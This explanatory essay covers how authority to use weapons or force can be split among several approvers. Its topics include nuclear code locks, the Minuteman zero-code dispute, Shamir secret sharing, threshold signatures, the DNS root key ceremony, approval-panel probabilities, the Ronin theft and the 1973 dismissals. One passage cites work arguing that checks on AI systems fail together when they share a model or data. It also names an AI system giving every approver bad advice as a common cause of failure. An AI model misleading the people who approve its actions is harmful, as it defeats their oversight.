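Longer codes and limited tries both protect against guessing. Suppose a lock allowed ten tries (the table does not give the real numbers). Someone guessing at random would have 1 chance in 1,000 of opening a four-digit lock, 1 in 100,000 with six digits and 1 in 100 billion with twelve. Twelve digits is about the practical limit, because the American weapons laboratories found that people could not use longer codes in battlefield conditions. The length of the code is therefore a compromise between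 ensuring that the weapon works when its use is ordered and preventing unauthorized use. According to Anderson, about half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks twenty years after the programme began.

The use of several codes followed a change in strategy. In the early 1960s planners thought only of unlocking every weapon or none. Once doctrine called for a measured response, the president might want to unlock only the nuclear artillery in Germany, for example. Engineers also had to let technicians open a weapon for maintenance without learning anything about the codes for other weapons.

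They solved this with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. In a simple version, the code for weapon number *i* would be *f*(*M*, *i*), where *M* is a master code and *f* is a one-way function. Anyone who has *M* can work out the code for every weapon, but a technician who learns the code for weapon 12 can't use it to work out *M* or the code for weapon 13. Anderson reports that American systems now get the same effect from public-key cryptography, in which one key can be public without revealing the matching secret key. The design deliberately limits people at the bottom to a single weapon or a small batch, while whoever holds the master code can open them all.

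More recent designs also respond to tampering by disabling the weapon until it is repaired at the factory. The designers said they aimed to stop even a thief with a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from causing a nuclear explosion without the code. That would achieve the purpose Wiesner thought out of reach in 1962, but outsiders cannot check whether the designs succeed because the details are secret.

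### Authorization, environment, intent

Entering the correct code is only one of the conditions for an American warhead to explode. Anderson lists them as "authorization, environment, intent".

Authorization means that the president, or a lawful successor, has approved the use of the weapon. In early systems this was a four-digit code. For the environmental condition, sensors check that the weapon is going through what it would in real use. A missile warhead should undergo weightlessness, and an artillery shell an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. Demolition charges that soldiers carry to the target have no such distinctive journey, so the army keeps them in special containers instead. Intent means that the officer in charge of the aircraft, ship or unit unmistakably commands the weapon's use. Aircrew typically enter a six-digit code, and Minuteman officers turn their two keys.

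Two of these conditions depend on people. The president's side supplies the authorization, and the officers supply the intent. A lock with a code that only the president's side has therefore stops officers from using a weapon on their own initiative, but it does not let the president use the weapon without them. If a machine supplied the intent on command, providing the code would be the only step that still required a person.

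### The eight zeros

Kennedy's order concerned weapons with NATO commands, so it did not cover the Minuteman missiles in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on coded locks for those missiles until a feasibility report was ready. The best-known dispute about nuclear codes is over what the Air Force did instead.

A PAL code unlocks a warhead, while a launch-enabling code unlocks a missile so that it will accept a launch command from its crew. The authentication codes in the last section only show that an order is genuine. The Minuteman dispute is about a launch-enabling code.

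In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged that the Air Force had kept the code for the locks on Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about delays to a proper launch than about an improper one. When the House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true, the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

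Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 technical manual shows the launch-enabling panel with its eight code switches at zero and gives zeros as the normal setting. The launch checklist had a step for a crew member to turn the enabling switch, but none for entering a different code first. The March 1978 checklist included that step. Blair wrote that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the switches stayed at zero throughout a launch procedure.

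The manual leaves little doubt about the normal setting. The crews' testimony and the missing step together make a strong case that crews would have left the zeros in place in a real launch. Anderson mentions another view, that the zeros were only a use-control code, which would make the story less alarming but not false.

Blair quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, on a 1977 programme to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. By the command's own account, the crews had the code until then. That matters more than what the digits were, because a random eight-digit number kept in the same room would have restrained the crews no better than eight zeros. They still had to turn their keys together, but they needed nothing from outside to make the missiles accept a launch command.

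The change was meant to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to use fewer crews, each serving more often, and to let one officer sleep during a shift. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule. Allowing this weakened the rule, so the command compensated by moving the code out of the launch center. Since then the code has arrived with the launch order. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the codes for enabling and launching the Minuteman III now come from Strategic Command and the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government.

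### British submarines

Britain has kept its submarines free of such locks. The prime minister is the only person in the country who may order a nuclear strike (The Japan Times, 2025), but the officers on board do not need a code from him or anyone else ashore to carry one out. When Keir Starmer, the prime minister, visited HMS Vanguard during a launch drill in March 2025, the crew showed him where they keep the launch key.

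For years the British government would not discuss coded locks on its nuclear weapons. When Lord Kennet asked about the new Trident missiles in 1995, a minister replied that the government did not comment on such arrangements in detail (Hansard, 1995). The arrangements became public in 2007, when the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that a submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office. The defence ministry defended its safeguards (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). According to the UK Defence Journal, the system relies purely on military discipline, and Britain's air-dropped bombs, withdrawn in 1998, had only a simple key lock like those on bicycles.

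Pride was part of the reason. When officials planned to fit PALs, the Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders, as the World Socialist Web Site (2007) reported from the *Newsnight* programme. Another reason was strategic, since the submarines exist to retaliate after an attack that may have destroyed London, and a captain could not do so if he needed a code from a government that no longer existed. The US Navy also did without coded locks on its missile submarines for most of the Cold War, and added a form of code control only in the 1990s.

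A British prime minister writes to the submarine captains in advance. The entry *Letters of last resort* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes four identical handwritten letters, one for each submarine, which stay sealed on board. They apply if an attack has destroyed the government and has killed or disabled both the prime minister and a deputy the prime minister chose for this purpose. A letter that orders retaliation is a standing authorization, meaning approval in advance for a class of actions that nobody will approve individually. The captain and his officers have to decide whether the conditions for opening the letter have arisen.

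British officers therefore have more power than American missile crews, both to refuse an order to fire and to physically fire without one from the prime minister. The boat's officers control the safe that holds the launch equipment, so a captain still needs other people, and the navy trains the crew to notice a rogue. This is closer to the older kind of enforcer consent, because a few people who know one another hold the weapon and must agree to use it. It also shares the older kind's danger that they may agree to do something no government wants.

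### Who holds the code

A coded lock moves the power to act from many local commanders to whoever holds the code, who is not necessarily the head of government. An American president's card only identifies him. The codes that unlock the missiles come from the command system, and the officials and officers who run that system could in principle withhold the codes, as a brigade commander could withhold his ammunition.

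Moving the code up the chain of command helps guard against the "Colonel's Revolt" that worried Holifield, because a colonel who seizes a depot full of locked weapons gains very little. But the same lock would also disarm a colonel defending a parliament. If a robot force had locks that opened only to the president's code, its local commanders could not use the robots against him or withhold them from him, so he would be protected from mutiny and would not have to persuade anyone.

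Giving copies of the code to more people could reduce this danger, but anyone with a copy could unlock the weapon alone. Keeping only one or two copies brings back Lemnitzer's fear. That fear returned in the late 1970s, when American planners worried that a Soviet strike on the leadership would leave an intact arsenal that nobody could unlock.

Dividing the code among several people does not let any of them act alone, because each holds only a part and must find others who agree. The old split-knowledge combination lock divided the code between two people. Either could veto the weapon's use by withholding their part, which is what a check on a ruler requires. But if either died in an attack, the weapon stayed locked even if the survivor and the government wanted to use it.

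## Splitting a key among several holders

The simplest way to divide a code between two people is to cut it in half, as with the old combination locks, but each of them then has only the other half to guess. An outsider guessing a twelve-digit code faces a trillion possibilities, while someone who holds six of the digits faces only a million. Anderson's chapter, *Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the key would have to be twice as long to stay as strong if one holder changed sides.

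A better method is to give the two people numbers that add up to the key. Suppose the key is 7 and sums start again from 0 after 16 (arithmetic modulo 17). One person gets a random number, say 15, and the other gets 9, because 15 + 9 = 24, which is 7 more than 17. The person with the 15 learns nothing about the key, since the other number could be anything from 0 to 16 and each possibility would give a different key. Banks have managed cash machine keys this way.

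Adding numbers stops the leak, but neither person can use the key without the other. Anderson explains that in nuclear command, nobody can be sure that the people at the equipment will agree "without discussion or query" to start a nuclear war. Planners therefore wanted more holders than were needed to use the weapon, so that others could act if one was dead or unwilling. Spare holders make the weapon more dependable but weaken each holder's veto.

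Padlocks are a clumsy way to enforce such a rule. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. Two different groups can't share that lock, because together they have at least six members and should be able to open every lock. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

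### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a curve instead of locks to divide a secret so that any k holders can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. This is a form of secret sharing, and each holder's part is called a share. Shamir and George Blakley, who devised a geometric version, published independently in the same year. According to Anderson, fear of being left with a locked arsenal after a Soviet strike helped inspire this work.

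Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial curve of degree k − 1. To share a secret s among n people, a dealer picks a prime number p larger than both s and n, chooses the other coefficients at random from 0 to p − 1, and writes down

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

The secret is the value of the curve at x = 0. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on.

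In a 2-of-3 scheme the curve is a straight line. With p = 17, a secret of 7 and a random slope of 3, the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, and the three shares are 10, 13 and 16. If holder 2 is missing, holders 1 and 3 still know that the line passes through 10 at x = 1 and 16 at x = 3. It rises by 6 in two steps, so it rises by 3 in one. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret.

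Computers do the same thing by multiplying each share by a coefficient and adding the results. The coefficient for holder i is the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other participating holders j, so it depends only on which holders take part. For holders 1 and 3, the coefficients are 3/2 and −1/2. Modulo 17, these become 10 and 8, because dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9 (2 × 9 = 18, which counts as 1). The sum is 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17.

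One share reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but such a line can have any value at x = 0. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 8, the slope would be 2, and if it were 12, the slope would be 15, since 12 + 15 = 27, which is 10 modulo 17. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the dealer was equally likely to choose any slope. Without the modulus, using ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, holder 1 could tell that the secret was less than 10.

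The same argument works for any threshold. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* states as a theorem that any k shares give back the secret exactly, and that the shares of any k − 1 holders have the same probabilities whatever the secret is. Those k − 1 shares therefore contain no information about the secret, so no computer can extract any, however fast it is. A person with k − 1 shares can only guess, with the same odds as a person with none. For a secret modulo 17 those odds are one in 17, so real systems use very large primes.

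### Ministers and generals

The approvers need not all count equally. Anderson uses Blakley's geometric method to implement a hypothetical British rule for arming a weapon if the prime minister has been assassinated. Two cabinet ministers could arm it, or three generals, or one minister and two generals.

The weapon's code is a point C on a vertical axis. The designer draws a random line through C and gives each minister a different point on that line. Two ministers can draw the line between their points and see where it meets the axis. The designer also chooses a random plane that contains the line and gives each general a point elsewhere on the plane. Three generals can reconstruct the plane from their points and find C where it meets the axis. One minister and two generals also have three points on the plane, so they can do the same. One minister and one general have only two points, which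 do not determine the plane, and the line between them misses C.

The rule distinguishes between ministers and generals but does not require approval from both groups. In effect, a minister has three votes, a general has two, and using the weapon requires six, so three generals can authorize its use without any civilian.

A designer can combine the two methods above to require both ministers and generals. He splits the key into two numbers that add up to it, such as the 15 and the 9, then shares the 15 among the ministers and the 9 among the generals. If each group has a 2-of-3 rule, recovering the key takes at least two ministers and two generals. All the generals together would have only the 9, and they could learn nothing about the key from that number alone. A rule for police drones could likewise require approvals from judges and members of parliament as well as police chiefs, so that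 a ruler who controlled every police chief would still need the others.

Weighted rules can also conceal one person's control. Shamir describes a company where signing a cheque takes three shares. Executives have one share each, vice-presidents have two and the president has three, so the president can sign alone. The number of people needed to meet a threshold therefore depends on how many shares each person has, and on what happens when someone is absent or dies. Anderson warns against letting a commander's death leave his deputy with both halves of a key, and says banks have to watch for the same problem when staff delegate their powers.

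### Signing without assembling the key

In Shamir's example, each executive of a company has a card with one share of the signing key. A machine rebuilds the key from three cards, signs the cheque and destroys its copy. Shamir notes that the machine stores no secret between uses, so nobody has to protect it against inspection. But it holds the whole key during use, so someone who had tampered with it could keep a copy and then sign anything without the executives.

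This might be tolerable for a nuclear weapon with its own code, because the holders would rebuild that code at most once or twice. If police drones needed approval every week, the holders would expose the key every week. The three holders also give the machine the ability to approve any action, when they mean to approve only one.

Digital signatures allow narrower approval because a signer uses a private (secret) key to compute each signature from a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the message. A drone would therefore need only the public key to recognize a valid order, and a thief who took the drone apart would find nothing he could use to sign one. The order would have to name the place, time and permitted action so that nobody could reuse an old approval.

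In a multi-signature scheme, each approver has a separate private key. The drone stores the nine approvers' public keys and acts only if an order carries valid signatures from at least five of them. There is no joint key for anyone to rebuild or steal. However, every drone needs the current list of public keys, and whoever can change that list can choose the approvers.

A threshold signature looks like one person's signature, but k holders make it together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, give a full specification of one such method. The Internet Research Task Force published it as RFC 9591, an informational document that does not have the status of an internet standard. FROST starts from Shamir's shares and works because an ordinary Schnorr signature depends on the private key in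 a very simple way:

signature = random number + challenge × private key

The signers calculate a number called the challenge from the message, the public key and their commitments. Commitments are public values that fix the signers' random numbers without revealing them. The private key is a sum of shares, each multiplied by a number, so each holder can compute a piece of the signature from one share, and the pieces add up to the full signature.

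In the earlier example, holders 1 and 3 have shares 10 and 16, with coefficients 10 and 8. Suppose they choose the random numbers 4 and 6, and the challenge is 3.

- Holder 1 computes 4 + 10 × 10 × 3 = 304, which is 15 modulo 17.
- Holder 3 computes 6 + 8 × 16 × 3 = 390, which is 16 modulo 17.
- The two pieces add up to 31, which is 14 modulo 17.

Someone who had the whole key, 7, and used the random number 10 would get 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which also reduces to 14. The signature is the same, but neither holder learned the 7 and no machine assembled it. The random numbers hide the shares, so a holder must never use one twice. In the real protocol, each holder uses two random numbers per signature, which blocks a kind of forgery that worked against earlier schemes. The modulus in one version has 76 digits.

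Signing with FROST takes two rounds of messages. In the first, each signer sends commitments to a coordinator. In the second, the coordinator sends every signer the order to be signed and all the commitments, and each signer returns a piece of the signature. The coordinator adds up the pieces but holds no secret. Even a dishonest coordinator working with k − 1 dishonest signers cannot forge a signature, provided that the shares were generated and distributed securely and that the discrete logarithm problem is too hard to solve. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve it. The secrecy of Shamir's shares does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

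The coordinator chooses which signers to ask. In a 5-of-9 panel, a government that ran the coordinator could send its request to the five most compliant approvers, and the other four might never hear of it. The mathematics doesn't prevent this, so a panel that wanted all nine to know would need a separate rule, such as requiring drones to ignore any order not already published to everyone.

Connolly and colleagues also treat refusal as a fault. Every signer the coordinator selects has to take part correctly or the attempt fails, so one person can stall it by sending a bad piece or not answering. They suggest the coordinator might exclude such people from future signing. This is sensible if the signers are computers in a payment network, but on a panel that exists so that people can refuse, it would let the government exclude anyone who refused.

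### Checking, replacing and identifying the holders

A careless or dishonest dealer might hand out shares that do not lie on the same curve, and the holders would discover this only when they tried to use them. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check in advance. The dealer publishes a public number g raised to the power of each coefficient, which in the example gives g⁷ and g³. Holder 3, whose share is 16, checks that g¹⁶ equals g⁷ × (g³)³, which is true because 7 + 3 × 3 = 16. With large numbers this check is still easy, but working back from the published powers to the coefficients is impractical. The holders also have to compare the powers they received, in case the dealer sent them different ones.

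These checks show that the shares fit together, but not that the dealer has deleted the key. Connolly and colleagues require the dealer to delete the key and all the shares after distributing them, but the holders would have to take his word for it. If a defence ministry created the key for its own robots and kept a copy, the ministry could act without the panel's approval. Alternatively, the holders can generate the key jointly. Each holder picks a random number and splits it into shares for the group. The key is the sum of these numbers, but nobody ever computes that sum.

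Shares can leak over the years, so Shamir proposes replacing them from time to time without changing the secret. The dealer draws a new random curve that starts from the same point. With f(x) = 7 + 5x, the new shares modulo 17 are 12, 0 and 5. A thief who stole the old share 10 from holder 1 and later steals the new share 0 from holder 2 will draw a line through them and get 3 instead of the secret, 7.

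Issuing new shares does not disable the old ones, however. Two people who kept their old shares could still rebuild the 7, so security depends on former holders destroying theirs. If enough former approvers might have kept their shares, the only safe course is to make a new key and install the matching public key in every machine. A multi-signature scheme is easier to manage because removing someone's public key from the list ends that person's power without their cooperation, though the list must also be changed on every machine.

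The schemes also differ in what they record. Multi-signatures show whose keys approved an order, so a court could later question those people. A finished threshold signature does not show who made it. The coordinator can check the individual pieces and could keep them as a record, but outsiders would see only what its operator chose to release. An approver would be anonymous to the public and the courts but still exposed to reprisals from the operator, who could easily be the ruler.

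| | Rebuilding a shared key | Multi-signature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the whole key exists | In one machine at every use | Nowhere, as each approver has a separate key | Nowhere during signing, though a dealer may have had it |
| What the drone must store | One public key | All the public keys and the threshold | One public key |
| Who approved | The signature does not show it | The signatures show it | The signature does not show it, but a record of the pieces can |
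| How to remove an approver | Issue new shares and destroy enough old ones, or change the key | Change the list on every drone | Issue new shares and destroy enough old ones, or change the key |

### The signing ceremony for the internet's root zone

One working institution already requires several people to take part before an organization can use its most important key. The key protects the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that this root key signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone, the top level of the directory, so that devices everywhere can check that nobody has altered the answers they receive. If this failed, users could end up on malicious sites without noticing.

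An affiliate of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, manages the root key as part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) function. The company Verisign manages the second key. About four times a year, IANA staff and a group of outsiders meet in one of two secure buildings, one in Virginia and one in California, to sign the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months.

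Seven of the outsiders serve as crypto officers at each building, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that contains the root key. Seven others hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them would have to come together to recover that key after a disaster. All seven must prove every year that they still have their shares.

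So IANA applies secret sharing only to the key that protects the backup. The root key is stored whole inside the module, and the 3-of-7 rule depends on the module's design rather than on Shamir's proof. The officers activate the module with smartcards. All the cards use the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN adds no more protection than the Minuteman's zeros did. The protection comes from the difficulty of obtaining the cards.

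The cards stay in the building, in safe deposit boxes inside a safe. Each officer takes home the key to one box, but the box opens only if a staff member also uses a second key, the guard key, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). Other staff have the combination to the safe containing the module, and the staff member who runs the ceremony may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. Anderson's ministers and generals lack a mixed rule like this one, under which a conspiracy would need both three officers and the staff.

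But the staff have the building, the module and the cards, so only metal boxes and the fear of detection stop them from acting without the officers. Much of the procedure is therefore designed to make tampering visible. In *Signing the root in public* (2025), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, one officer describes attending as an observer as well as a keyholder, and checking serial numbers, seals and tamper-evident bags. The required number of officers must stay while the module is active, so they can stop a ceremony by leaving if something goes wrong.

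IANA also publishes an unusually full record. At the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California, participants signed the keys for the last quarter of the year, and staff destroyed two old modules. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the script with handwritten or typed annotations, the signing computer's operating system, and logs from the computer and the module. Anyone can use these materials to compare what the participants did with the script.

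IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers and seven shareholders, who come from 17 countries, including Chile, China, Tanzania and the United States. People directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign cannot serve. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the holders are unpaid volunteers who pass a background check, though they can ask for help with travel costs. IANA may retire officers after five years, but it replaces at most one for that reason at each regular ceremony. One current officer and three current shareholders have served since 2010.

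The officers approve three months of signatures well before anyone uses them, and cannot take them back after leaving the ceremony. The August ceremony also produced four alternative sets of signatures, because a new root key was due to take over on 11 October 2026, according to a presentation on the website of DNS-OARC, a forum for people who run the system. Judging by the titles of the signing logs, the alternatives covered going ahead with the change, postponing it and backing out. Presumably the operators could then choose among them without calling the officers back.

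This is a standing authorization, limited by IANA's policy that no signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, IANA added an exception that lets the operators have signatures made further in advance and stored if they have good reason to fear that they cannot hold later ceremonies on time. The two operators and their executives must agree to this, but the policy does not require the officers' separate consent. It also calls for emergency procedures in case too few outsiders can attend.

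These arrangements suit a routine task. IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, but a request to use force against a crowd might need an answer within minutes. The officers also have a fairly clear standard for what they approve, since the root key may be used only to sign the root zone's keys or to prove that the root key itself exists. They check that a known procedure has taken place, whereas an approver on a police panel would have to judge whether the police were telling the truth about the crowd.

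### What a valid signature proves

If the shares are secure and the mathematical assumptions hold, no one can produce a valid signature with fewer than k shares. For a machine that accepts only valid signatures, this is a stronger guarantee than any commander's promise to consult his colleagues. It holds even against a ruler who knows the whole design and has a very large budget.

But the theorem applies to the number of shares, not the number of people, so one person with five shares can produce the same signature as five people with one each. The thieves in the Ronin cryptocurrency theft of 2022 obtained enough keys to meet the threshold. A signature also doesn't show what the signers knew. In the Bybit theft of 2025, the real keyholders approved a transfer that was not what they thought it was. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message before signing. A computer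 can confirm that a payment is in the right format, but it is much harder to confirm that a crowd is violent.

A signature is equally valid whether the signer thinks the order is right or signs out of fear because the secret police have arrested their family. Valid signatures also don't show whether five approvers are independent or all owe their careers to the president. IANA tries to establish its holders' independence through measures such as background checks and the ban on people from the organizations that run the root zone, although its own staff choose the holders.

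## How many approvers, how independent, and who appoints them

A ruler who wants approval for an unlawful order has to find k approvers out of n who will accept it. Suppose that each approver would accept with probability p, and that each decides without regard to the others. The chance that at least k accept is then

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for every j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j people accept. A 2-of-2 rule has only one term, p². Under a 5-of-9 rule there are 126 ways to choose five people out of nine, so with p = 0.1 the chance that exactly five accept is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.083%. Adding the cases in which six or more accept brings the total to about 0.09%.

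The table applies the formula to four rules. The last column gives the chance that a proper order gets through if every approver would accept it but each is reachable only 90% of the time.

| Rule | Unlawful order passes, p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | Proper order passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 47% | 91% | 99.95% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 9.9% | 73% | 99.9% |
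| 8-of-9 | under 0.00001% | 0.04% | 7.1% | 77% |

If the approvers are careful and each has a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order (p = 0.1), a 5-of-9 panel is about one-eleventh as likely to approve it as a pair. At p = 0.3 the panel is slightly more likely to approve it than the pair, and at p = 0.6 it is twice as likely. The two rules give equal protection when p is between 0.28 and 0.29. The panel needs five approvals rather than two, but it can approve an order that four members refuse, whereas one refusal stops a pair. Enlarging the panel while keeping a simple majority rule strengthens whichever tendency the members have, so at p = 0.6 an 11-of-21 panel would approve the unlawful order about 83% of the time.

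Adding approvers without raising the threshold always makes approval easier. At p = 0.1, a 5-of-15 rule lets through 1.3% of unlawful orders, about fourteen times as many as a 5-of-9 rule. The 2-of-5 row, which is the Minuteman squadron's rule if each crew counts as one approver, shows how much spare keyholders weaken a rule that requires two approvals.

A proper order is much more likely to be approved by a 5-of-9 panel than by a pair. The pair fails if either person is out of reach, which happens 19% of the time. The panel fails only if at least five people are out of reach, and the chance of that is the same 0.09% as before. So 5-of-9 does better than 2-of-2 on both sides of the always/never problem as long as p is below about 28%. An 8-of-9 rule is far stricter, but police facing a real armed attack would be without their drones nearly one time in four.

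Nobody has measured p for a real panel, and it would differ between approvers and between orders. A ruler would presumably describe an unlawful order in the way most likely to win approval.

### One influence on everybody

The formula assumes that approvers decide independently. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of something that sways all of them at once, such as a forged intelligence report, a threat to every approver's family or bad advice from an AI system that they all use. The chance that an unlawful order passes a 5-of-9 panel at p = 0.1 becomes

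0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0009 ≈ 5.1%

This is 57 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared influence. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or influence defeats several supposedly independent checks. The corresponding risk for a pair is about 6%, so going from two approvers to nine now reduces the risk very little. Adding approvers cannot bring it below 5%. Reducing the chance of the shared influence from 5% to 1% would bring the risk with nine approvers down to 1.1%.

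A shared failure can also block proper orders. If there is a 5% chance that a network failure cuts off all nine approvers, the panel's chance of approving a proper order falls from 99.9% to about 95%.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this point to the authorization of AI systems. They argue that the number of checks alone gives little assurance, because checks that share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption may fail together, so designers have to investigate whether the checks are independent. They add that reviewers need enough information and a practical ability to refuse.

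### Five keys at Ronin

The Ronin theft of 2022 shows how a 5-of-9 rule can depend on a single organization. The games company Sky Mavis ran the Ronin network, which had a "bridge" for moving cryptocurrency to and from another network, Ethereum. Nine computers called validators each held a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine, so anyone who controlled the company's systems needed only one more signature from the other five.

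That remaining check was also missing. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more traffic than it could handle and asked for help from Axie DAO, a separate organization that ran one of the other validators. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), so Sky Mavis could still produce all five signatures by itself. On 23 March 2022 thieves who had broken into its systems took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar, worth roughly $625 million according to Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M*. Nobody noticed for six days, until a customer could not withdraw his money. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

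Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were not keeping up with the network, and a higher threshold would have delayed legitimate withdrawals. Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause of the theft. Afterward, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight and planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100.

That diagnosis seems incomplete. A hundred validators would have given no protection if Sky Mavis had run fifty of them and held permission to sign for one more. The rule required a minimum number of keys, but security depended on how many organizations an attacker had to defeat. A police panel could have the same fault if five of its nine members worked for the interior ministry, or if busy members let the chairman's office sign for them. Auditors would have to check who can use each key today, including anyone whose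 temporary permission was never revoked.

### The dismissals of October 1973

A ruler can get around a multi-party rule if he can replace the people whose approval it requires. In May 1973 the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate the Watergate break-in and allegations against President Nixon and his staff. A Justice Department regulation protected Cox from removal "except for extraordinary improprieties on his part". That autumn Cox insisted that the White House obey a court order to hand over recordings of Nixon's conversations.

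On Saturday 20 October Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Robert Bork, the solicitor general and third in line, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that day. In *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director*, Nixon (1973) told Bork that the government could not function if its employees were "free to ignore in this fashion the instructions of the President".

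This became known as the Saturday Night Massacre. Nixon needed one official's consent, and the law let him keep replacing that official. If each candidate would independently accept with probability p, the chance that at least one of m candidates accepts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At p = 0.1, that is 27% after three candidates and 52% after seven. At p = 0.3, it is 66% after three. Bork may not have acted out of loyalty to Nixon. He later said that he had meant to resign afterwards, but that Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the good of the department.

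In November a federal judge, Gerhard Gesell (1973), held in *Nader v. Bork* that the dismissal was illegal. He found that nobody claimed Cox had committed an extraordinary impropriety. Bork had revoked the regulation three days after dismissing Cox, and less than three weeks later the department issued a nearly identical one for a new prosecutor. Gesell called the revocation a ruse. Richardson had also given the Senate detailed commitments about Cox's independence before it confirmed him, but Gesell held that they had no legal force.

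The ruling came 25 days after the dismissal and did not reinstate Cox, who had not joined the case and was returning to Harvard. The investigation survived under his successor, and Nixon, facing impeachment, announced his resignation the following August. Replacing the officials did not save him, because prosecutors, Congress and the courts had months to respond. A president who wanted to send drones against a crowd might need a compliant panel for only one evening.

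Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon adviser, described the same method for American nuclear orders in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Trump era sparks new debate about nuclear war authority* (2017). If the head of Strategic Command refused to launch, the president could tell the defense secretary to order him to do it. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, "you either get a new secretary of defense or get a new commander". General John Hyten, who then held the command, said that he would refuse an illegal order. He expected the president to ask him for legal options instead, but that assumes the president would accept the refusal.

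A ruler can also gain considerable influence over a panel before his appointees form a majority. Suppose he fills some seats on a 5-of-9 panel with people who accept every order, while each remaining member accepts an unlawful order with probability 0.1.

| Loyal members | Chance that an unlawful order passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 100% |

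### Choosing and keeping approvers

Fixed terms, the obvious answer to the events of 1973, have just become much weaker in the United States. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, had seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members without alleging any of these, leaving two Republicans on a commission of five. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that he had acted lawfully and the limits on removal were unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the one exception the court left, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

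A panel that decides whether police or soldiers may use force would have trouble fitting that exception. According to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*, the court also signalled that the Federal Reserve might be a special case, but because of its role in monetary policy, which such a panel would not share. Congress might therefore have to place American approvers outside the executive branch, and a president could then argue that Congress was taking away his powers as commander-in-chief. Other countries' constitutions may allow firmer protection for approvers.

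Fixed terms only slow capture, even where courts enforce them. If nine approvers serve nine-year terms and one retires each year, a president who appoints all the replacements has a majority after about five years. With 18-year terms and a vacancy every two years, he would need about ten. But a bribed or intimidated approver would be just as hard to remove as any other.

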